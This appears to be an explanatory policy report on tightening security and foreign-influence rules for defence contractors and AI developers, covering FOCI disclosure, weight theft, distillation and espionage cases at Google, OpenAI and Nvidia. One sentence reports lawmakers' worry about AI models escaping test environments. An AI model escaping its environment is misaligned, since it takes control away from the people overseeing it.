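# Whether government contractors and AI firms should face a crackdown over security and foreign-influence risks

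## What a crackdown would change, and for which firms

Foreign governments try to obtain American defence technology and, increasingly, American artificial intelligence. The United States has required its defence contractors to follow security rules for decades. It requires far less of AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI that train the most capable general AI models. Some officials, lawmakers and campaigners now want much stricter rules for both groups. Others accept that the danger is real but object to particular measures or to how the government has begun to impose them.

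### What counts as a crackdown

A crackdown means stricter security rules, which a government can impose in three ways. It can cover more firms, as a rule the Pentagon proposed in May 2026 would do by extending foreign-ownership checks from companies that handle classified information to most companies with defence awards above $5 million. It can make voluntary measures compulsory, for instance by ordering AI developers to meet security standards that they now choose for themselves. Or it can raise the penalties for breaking existing rules, through fines, cancelled contracts or a supply-chain-risk designation. That designation is an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it can shut the firm out of government work.

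Which firms bear the cost depends on the measure. The ownership rule would raise the annual caseload of the Pentagon's reviewing agency from roughly 2,000 to 41,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *DoD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures for Most Awards*. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed DFARS Rule Could Require Disclosures and Mitigation Related to Foreign Ownership* (2026) points out that many of the newly reviewed firms would be small businesses. Higher penalties in principle cost compliant firms nothing, though a heavy penalty attached to a vague rule tends to frighten careful firms into doing more than the rule requires.

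Companies can refuse all government help with security without breaking any rule. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks on a company's defences or help vet its staff.

Testing models for dangerous abilities is also separate from securing them, though politicians often ask for both at once. A test shows what a model could do for any user, including a paying customer. A security rule governs who can reach the model, so a developer could have a fairly harmless model and terrible security, or the reverse. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that ten House members of both parties had asked their leaders for laws on "AI oversight, security, and transparency",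 and that their immediate worry was models that had escaped from test environments rather than been stolen.

The distinction between voluntary and compulsory review is less clear in practice than on paper. A June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic gave officials early access to its newest model, and the government still put export controls on it. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) therefore questions how voluntary the review is.

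### Four kinds of firm

The rules a company must already follow depend mostly on what it sells and to whom. A cleared contractor, such as a builder of fighter aircraft, is a company that the US government has approved to handle classified information. Many more companies hold defence contracts but never handle classified information. They machine parts, write software or run warehouses. Some of them hold controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires them to protect even though it is not secret. Engineering drawings for a military vehicle are one example.

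Some AI developers sell their models to government agencies, and others do not. A developer whose staff handle classified information needs approval for that work, and the rules for cleared contractors then apply to that part of its business.

| Kind of firm | Disclosure of foreign ownership and influence | Cybersecurity | Staff vetting | Protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared contractor | Required | Required, for classified and for controlled unclassified information | Required for staff with classified access | No separate duty |
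| Contractor doing only unclassified work | **Proposed** for most awards above $5 million | Required, and stricter for controlled unclassified information | No general duty | No separate duty |
| AI developer that sells to government | Mostly exempt, even under the proposal | Depends on the contract | Only for staff who need clearances | No federal standard; California requires large developers to publish their practices |
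| AI developer that does not | None | No general federal standard | No general duty | Same as the row above |

The first two rows are fuller than the last two because the older rules cover the government's own information, such as classified files and technical drawings that a firm holds on the government's behalf. The weights of a commercial AI model belong to its developer, so those rules mostly don't cover them, even when a foreign intelligence service would want the model more than any government files the firm holds.

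AI firms that sell to the government may still fall outside the proposed ownership rule. Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026) explains that the rule excludes commercial products and services unless officials specifically decide to include them. A subscription to a general AI model will often count as a commercial service. A final version of the rule was due later in 2026, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026).

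The lower rows need some qualification. Export law applies to all four kinds of firm. A company may need a licence to release controlled technology to a foreign person, even inside the United States and even if it has never had a government customer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of security. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring companies that offer the most capable general models to protect those models adequately, whoever their customers are.

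### Weights, theft and influence

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gives useful answers, which for a leading model takes months and an enormous amount of computing. But the weights can be copied as quickly as any other large files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model.

A stolen copy of a model is hard to take back. A developer that catches a customer misusing its model can close the account and update the safeguards on its own servers. Neither step affects a copy on someone else's machines. The thief can duplicate the copy, retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and take as long as they like to search it for weaknesses. Nobody else can verify that every copy has been deleted. Developers of open-weight models give up the same control by choice when they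 publish the weights for anyone to download.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of distillation by Chinese companies, while few cases of stolen weights are known. The small number of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy agency that had stolen a model would have every reason to use it quietly.

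Foreign influence, unlike the theft of information, acts on the decisions a company's managers make. American officials use the term foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) for a foreign interest's power to affect a company's management or operations in ways that could harm national security. SmallGovCon's *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* reproduces the legal wording, under which this power may come through shares, contracts or a say in who joins the board. The power counts whether a foreign government is using it now or could use it in future.

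If a state-backed fund buys a fifth of a company that makes drone parts, its representative on the board can legally argue for moving a production line abroad or dropping an awkward Pentagon customer. Encryption does not protect the company against that influence, nor does disclosing its shareholders protect it against hackers.

The two dangers overlap. In justifying its proposed rule, the Pentagon argued that adversaries had used ownership and influence to reach sensitive information and critical technologies (quoted in Venable's *Foreign Owned Defense Firms Take Note*, 2026). In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one of Beijing's many tools. Chinese actors also buy compiled data from vendors, intercept data in transit and use their position in markets such as drones to gather more. A measure that closes one of these routes will probably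 shift some of the activity to the others, which is a reason to judge each measure by the route it closes.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

The year brought several security cases and some abrupt government action. In January a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). In June there was a House hearing on AI espionage, and the export order took two Anthropic models offline worldwide for 18 days. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) opens with that shutdown. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer over an alleged hidden recorder, and in the autumn Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's reported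 contacts with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset became a political controversy. By late November OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). AI models had also become more valuable to steal. Anthropic's Mythos models could find weaknesses in computer networks so quickly that a stolen copy would itself be a weapon.

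### Who wants what

The Trump administration has not settled on one view. The prevailing White House view is that America will win the AI race by keeping regulation light, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). But the administration's June order was the first to use export controls to restrict foreign access to the most advanced AI models.

Some of the loudest pressure for more comes from the president's own supporters. Amy Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement, chairs Humans First, a campaign group that wants democratic oversight of AI. The group began the year as a cross-party effort. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that in March it brought together followers of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and an organiser from the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later, the article says,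 it relaunched under Kremer as a body of "grassroots conservatives".

The group's demands concern testing and security. In May it led an open letter asking Trump to require safety tests before developers release their most powerful models, citing nuclear material and aircraft certification as precedents (The Decoder, *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*). The security demands followed in October, when it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Two weeks later, Casiano (2026, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*) reported Kremer's warning about foreign nationals inside AI companies.

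Kremer's argument covers more than model weights. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information," she said, in remarks that Mint also carried; it is enough to learn what a company is working on and who its partners are. She is right, and that makes her proposal very broad, because a large share of any company's staff know such things. Nationality is also an awkward basis for deciding which of them to restrict. The man accused in the OpenAI recording case is a Saudi citizen but a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and export law does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a limit based on that law would not have covered him.

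Lawmakers of both parties have raised concerns about theft, but they focus on different kinds. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for details of their defences and of every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. He warned that a single theft could wipe out the American lead.

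The Republican chairs John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino have concentrated on distillation and on American companies that build products with Chinese models. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* describes an investigation into these practices. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Some of their remedies would also burden American firms. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026), one remedy is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, which would give contractors a new duty to know which models their software contains.

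Outside government, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat the leading labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Under that approach, the labs' security measures would be unlikely to stay voluntary for long.

Some lawyers support a narrower approach to staff. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security, proposes vetting that becomes stricter as access increases. Most employees would have their immigration status checked and their names searched against restricted-party lists. People who work with unreleased models would also be asked about their travel, contacts and money abroad, and the few who could move raw model weights would face the most rigorous scrutiny. The lawyers want to keep foreign researchers in American labs and think a general ban would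 send them to competitors. They agree with Kremer that staff should be vetted more closely, but disagree over whether the level of vetting should depend on nationality or on a person's access and conduct.

A last group objects less to strict rules than to wide discretion in applying them. In an August letter to the administration, five Senate Democrats said its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" encourages customers to turn to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for a framework in statute, so a crackdown written into law with published criteria would meet much of their complaint. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, called the government's handling of the June controls seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and wants standing channels between officials and developers instead. Magnier (2026), in *US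 hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported that some witnesses at the June hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

Others think a statute would not be enough. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects the state to take more control whatever anyone says, but fears that frontier AI will end up in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that leaving developers alone is unlikely to work. Ball also rejects a licensing agency because it would concentrate too much power. Ball opposes nationalisation too, partly because foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at the leading labs, and a government-run project might not be able to employ them.

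## Known cases of espionage and suspected foreign influence

People who want a crackdown tend to cite three cases from 2026: the theft of trade secrets from Google, the alleged hidden recorder at OpenAI and an alleged affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Prosecutors have proved far more in the Google case than anyone has in the other two, but a judge threw out the espionage convictions in that case.

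| Case | Proved or admitted | Alleged or suspected | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Theft of trade secrets (he is appealing) | A plan to benefit the Chinese government | That he had such a plan when he copied the files |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Nothing yet; he pleaded not guilty | Secret recording of company meetings | Any work for a foreign state |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | An undisclosed affair with a customer's executive; smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips into China | Her ties to Chinese intelligence; diversion of chips by her company | That he passed on secrets, or that she swayed US policy |

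### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account, and he continued for almost a year.

The files covered the custom AI chips on which Google trains its models, the network cards that link its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not describe the models themselves, so nobody could run a Google model with the files, but a company building its own training centre could use them to skip years of trial and error. Ding founded a company called Zhisuan in China in 2023, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan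 document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about Zhisuan, or about the Chinese start-up that had earlier offered to make him chief technology officer.

Figures for the size of the theft vary widely. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and a later one more than 1,000. The trial evidence totaled more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), drawing on Reuters, put the total at about 14,000 pages.

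Google did not detect the main theft while it was happening. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern scanned his badge so that he seemed to be in the office. In early December 2023, Google noticed a smaller batch of uploads and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files.

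He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, as Fortune (2024) reported, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company only then searched his network history and found the earlier copying, which had begun 19 months before and which its monitoring had missed.

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The Justice Department called the verdict the country's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

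The charges covered copying between May 2022 and April 2023, and Judge Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government during those months. The most suggestive evidence came later, when Ding circulated the Zhisuan document in November 2023 and applied to a state-backed talent programme around the same time. Taking the files would still be theft if he did it only to get rich, but the later application does not prove what he intended when he took them.

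On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The recommended range was zero to six months, but the judge considered that too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. The range was probably low because federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss. Google still had its files, and the defence could argue that nobody had shown any commercial use of them.

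The defence also argued that many Google employees and contractors could open the same documents. This did not persuade the jury, but such broad access would be a worrying weakness in Google's security.

In October the government went on to sanction five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions do not require a jury to agree on anyone's intent. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

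### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. The Justice Department alleges that around 28 September 2026 he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) describes the device as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a camera sensor and a memory card. Staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify who put it there. It fired Alfozan and called in the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October.

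Investigators say they found 540 recordings on one of an OpenAI employee's devices, including dozens from OpenAI meetings. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, prosecutors also say he used AI to generate transcripts, sorted them by date and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox.

The recordings run through September. If the device that staff found was installed on about the 28th, most of the earlier recordings must have come from somewhere else. Investigators found a similar device in Alfozan's bag, and UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* mentions photographs on his phone of another recorder and of televisions in other OpenAI rooms. So OpenAI may have found one recorder quickly after missing weeks of recording.

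Accounts of the security footage differ. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that it shows Alfozan planting a device on 5 October, several days after staff had found one. According to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026), he appears to look behind the television.

The evidence of Saudi connections is considerable but ambiguous. Prosecutors say Alfozan often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. "Saudi needs you more," the royal wrote, and Alfozan signalled agreement. He also searched an internal OpenAI tool for information about meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the state AI company. But Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*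 notes that the court filing does not state whether the royal asked him to record or steal anything. If he hoped for a senior job in Riyadh, he might have collected secrets only to impress his next employer. In October prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both.

The charge against Alfozan is much narrower. He faces a single count of using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He has pleaded not guilty. He is not charged with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting as an agent of a foreign government. The charge suits the evidence, because a prosecutor can prove illegal recording without showing that the conversations were valuable or that anyone abroad wanted them.

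FBI director Kash Patel said the device was allegedly meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's most advanced technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case had implications for national security. He later cited it as an example of "the lengths that people will go to", according to Asianet Newsable, without calling it state-sponsored.

In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign state. A week later prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Judge Alex Tse as saying at the same hearing, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The prosecutors' two statements are compatible, since an engineer's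 ordinary work could put confidential material on a computer, but they make it hard to tell how strong the case is.

Tse had kept Alfozan in jail in October as a flight risk. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh, a Saudi military official had paid for the tickets on which his wife and child had flown out, and the Saudi consulate had offered to cover his bail. His lawyers answered that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview booked for November.

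On 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and it scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer replied that he had complied with every condition of release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). No ruling had been reported by 5 December. His trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

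In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics of the kingdom. Authorities accused a second former employee, Ali Alzabarah, who left the country before they could charge him. Abouammo's conviction makes the suspicion about Alfozan reasonable, but it is not evidence about what Alfozan did.

### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the question of influence

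Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and some suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence. They have published no evidence, and NPR said in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) that it had not independently verified the claims. China denies them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, and Reuters could not reach her for comment. Jensen Huang says he does not believe she was a spy, and in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied ever giving her sensitive or confidential information.

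He resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump pressed for his return as technology shares fell. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return.

On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee and publicly conceded for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. Huang blamed this supply chain, saying the diversion happens at "our customers' customers' customer". He insisted that Nvidia had followed export law and had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it believed would divert them.

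Huang was more guarded about Megaspeed. Nvidia had tried to inspect chips at the company's sites, where machines can sit in boxes for months. Nvidia eventually suspected that Megaspeed was keeping some of those boxes from its inspectors, according to Huang's testimony in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Huang said it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, and a criminal investigation followed in 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

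By these dates, the affair continued for at least six months after Nvidia cut off the company where Alice Huang worked. Huang did not tell his board or the government about it. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether anything had raised a red flag, he answered, "No red flags."

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House committees that Alice Huang had asked for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China but did not get it. He also said he was not in charge of export controls, although lawmakers said Huang had described him as responsible for them. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes the Republican chairman Brian Mast, who thought Nvidia had probably kept the controls of a video-game chip maker. Confusion over who was responsible for export compliance would be a serious weakness in a chip company, regardless of Alice Huang's contact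 with its chief executive.

Jensen Huang personally lobbied Trump to loosen restrictions on chip sales to China, and the administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip there. NPR reports that nobody knows whether Alice Huang affected that lobbying. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to want the Chinese market, and Jensen Huang was criticising chip controls in public by 2023, well before the affair began. A case for foreign influence would need evidence that he changed his position, that he carried out a request from her, or that information reached Beijing through her, and nobody has made any such evidence public.

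Senators also asked about money. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* notes that a $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom came a couple of months before the H200 decision. The timing raises a question about corporate influence in Washington, which stricter rules on foreign influence would not address.

The measures that followed deal mainly with chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule against remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, closing a gap that let Chinese companies use hardware they could not legally buy. Lawmakers of both parties also want to act before the end of the year on bills that predate the scandal. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a chance to block sales to China.

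None of these measures would have required Huang to report the affair. People with security clearances must report close and continuing contact with foreign nationals, but running an important chip company does not by itself create that duty. The vetting proposals from Kremer and from the lawyers in Just Security target AI developers, not chipmakers.

Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. These steps are voluntary, and the committee will depend on what executives choose to tell it. Congress is still investigating. *Huang Admits In Bipartisan Grilling AI Chips Were Likely Smuggled To China* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has summoned Huang for the following week and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the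 Senate on 17 December.

### What defence contractors report

Defence contractors have a much longer record of confirmed espionage than AI developers. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft from Boeing and other contractors. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. Prosecutors could prove the state's role in Xu's case because they had caught the intelligence officer himself, whereas in most cases they catch only the employee.

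Cleared contractors must report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that oversees them. These can include hacking attempts, odd requests for price lists, unexpected conference invitations and job applications from people with an unusual interest in one component. DCSA counted about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025, up from just over 2,700 the year before, while the number of contact reports fell from about 32,000 to 22,000.

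So incidents rose by roughly 7 percent while reports fell by almost a third. The totals alone don't show whether espionage got worse, companies got better at filtering out trivial contacts, or reporting fatigue hid some real approaches.

Counts of reported incidents cannot measure theft, because an incident is typically an approach, and many approaches fail. One foreign buyer who writes to 20 companies can generate 20 reports, but nobody reports a hacker who copies a design unnoticed. The counts also depend on how well companies train their staff. A firm that starts taking security seriously will usually report more, so a tougher regime could raise the count even as theft falls.

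There is no comparable series, even an imperfect one, for AI developers. Outside any classified work, a developer has no general duty to tell DCSA about an unusual approach to one of its researchers. DCSA's figures show that foreign collectors persistently pursue American technology, but they can't be used to estimate how often anyone approaches staff at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Prosecution as a policy tool

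Prosecuting thieves is an alternative to regulating their employers, and it places no new requirements on companies that have done nothing wrong. In 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which pursued people who helped rival states acquire sensitive American technology. The strike force coordinated the original charges against Ding. A *New York Times* investigation in December 2026 covered the disbanding of the strike force and a new Justice Department task force.

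A specialist team is worth having, because these cases take years and need people who understand both export law and the technology. Replacing one team with another wastes some of that experience. But the Ding case suggests that prosecution has limits that reorganising prosecutors will not remove. Three years and eight months passed between his first upload and the verdict. The espionage convictions failed, the prison term was under a year, and any company in China that had received the files could have gone on using them.

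Prosecutors also depend on companies to notice the crime. In both employee cases, the employer found the first evidence. Google found it late and OpenAI found at least part of it early, and that difference probably mattered more than anything prosecutors did afterwards. Prosecution can punish a thief and may deter others, but it cannot replace access limits and monitoring, which are also the only measures likely to help against foreign hackers beyond the reach of American courts.

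### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

No leading developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts, found no confirmed case as of December 2025, and none had come to light by early December 2026. Ding took designs for computing systems rather than model weights. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data.

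Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online within days of the company offering it to approved researchers. In early 2024 Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both companies had already let the weights leave their own servers, so these leaks are little evidence of a spy agency's chances of breaking in, though they show how easily a copy spreads once outsiders have it.

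One explanation for the lack of confirmed thefts is that little theft has occurred. Foreign rivals have cheaper options, including distillation and downloading open-weight models for free. A leading model also loses much of its commercial value within a year, as better ones replace it. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so copying them should be easier to detect than Ding's uploads of PDFs. If many groups were trying to steal weights, some clumsy attempts would probably have become public.

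The employee cases give some support to the other explanation, that developers fail to detect theft. Google has one of the most experienced security teams in the industry, and it missed a year of uploads to an account on its own cloud service. The alleged recordings at OpenAI went on for weeks before staff found a device. On the evidence so far, neither man had help from a professional intelligence service, which might have been more patient in avoiding detection.

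Developers may also detect a breach without disclosing it publicly. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

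The law does not always require AI developers to disclose a theft of model weights. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Publicly traded companies, including Google and Meta, must disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors, but this rule has not covered privately held developers.

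The lack of publicly known cases can be weak evidence that no theft has occurred. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a capable state has stolen a leading model, and a one-in-four chance that such a theft would become public. Hearing of no theft should lower the first estimate only to about 16 percent. Noisy, amateur theft is much more likely to be discovered, so the lack of known cases is real evidence that it is rare.

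## Foreign ownership, control or influence over contractors

A foreign government can legally get what it wants from an American company by buying shares, lending money or becoming an important customer. Officials already check cleared contractors for this kind of leverage. The Pentagon now wants to check tens of thousands of companies that have never handled a classified document.

### What the three words mean

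Under American arms-export rules, a firm is foreign-owned when foreign persons hold more than half of its voting shares, according to eCFR's *Foreign ownership and foreign control* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). Foreign shareholders in a large listed company might together hold 51 percent, in thousands of small stakes that change hands every day. The company would formally be foreign-owned, even though none of those investors could influence its management.

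Control is the power to decide what a firm does. The arms-export rules presume foreign control once foreign persons hold 25 percent of the votes, unless one American holds at least as much. Officials who review foreign investments apply the looser test in eCFR's *Control*, which can be met by a dominant minority of votes, a special share or a contract. An investor with a 10 percent stake and a veto over the annual budget, for example, could block any spending even though it could not make the company do anything. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a minority investor with a veto over board decisions may need stronger restrictions than its stake alone would warrant.

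Influence is the vaguest of the three. The Pentagon's disclosure form defines it as overt or covert efforts that affect a company's decisions, products, relationships or even perceptions, which could describe much ordinary business. In Holland & Knight's *Understanding FOCI Mitigation* (2026), the trade lawyer Andrew McAllister gives the example of a company that owes a foreign company $20 million. The lender has no shares or vote, but it may be able to convert the debt into shares, and if the borrower runs short of cash, the lender may decide whether the borrower survives. Other influence leaves no written record, which is the worry behind the Nvidia affair.

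### How cleared contractors deal with foreign owners

The process begins with Standard Form 328 (SF-328). A company answers nine questions about its foreign ties and must document every "yes". The first question in the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025) is whether any foreign person directly or indirectly owns 5 percent or more of any class of the company's shares. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a newer revision, from February 2026.

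A company that answers "yes" to the 5 percent question must hand over its shareholder agreements, a chart of everyone above it in the ownership chain, and a list of owners with their citizenship and voting rights. It must also identify investors from the same country whose stakes together reach 5 percent. A "yes" does not mean that the company has failed.

A company with a foreign stake of only 4.9 percent must still declare its foreign directors and managers, its debts to and contracts with foreigners, and any single foreign source of 5 percent or more of its revenue, and it commits a crime if it lies on the form.

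DCSA then decides, without a set formula, whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, reviewers weigh the size and source of the foreign interest, whether a foreign government holds any of it, and how sensitive the company's work would be. They also consider any record of espionage against American targets, the company's compliance record, and security agreements between the United States and the investor's country. A 12 percent stake held by a Chinese state fund could therefore cause far more trouble than the same stake held by a Danish pension fund.

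A company under FOCI cannot gain access to classified information until it has remedies in place. One that already has access may keep it while it negotiates, as long as nothing suggests classified information is at risk. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes five remedies for foreign ownership, which place increasing limits on the owner.

| Remedy | When DCSA uses it | What the foreign owner loses | What the owner keeps |
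|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The stake is too small to bring a board seat, such as a British investor's 10 percent | Access to classified information, and any post from which it could influence classified work | Its shares and votes |
| Security control agreement | A minority stake brings a board seat, such as a Danish company's 25 percent | Any say over classified and export-controlled matters, which go to a committee of cleared American directors | Its board seat and a voice in the business |
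| Special security agreement | The foreigner effectively owns or controls the company | The same, plus any chance of a board majority | A minority of board seats and a voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | The foreigner effectively owns or controls the company | Its votes, which three cleared Americans cast as they see fit | The financial value of its stake, and approval over mergers, bankruptcy and a few other major steps |
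| Voting trust | The foreigner effectively owns or controls the company | The same as under a proxy agreement, plus legal title to its shares | The same as under a proxy agreement |

A majority owner therefore faces a trade-off between control of the company and the company's access to classified work. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a say in the business, but officials may have to make a formal finding of national interest before the company can access top-secret and certain other material. Under a proxy agreement, the company can compete for any classified contract because its owner no longer runs it, but the owner does not get even routine business visits.

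When the problem is a loan or a dominant customer, DCSA can ask the company to renegotiate the loan, find other sources of income or wall off the part of the business that does classified work.

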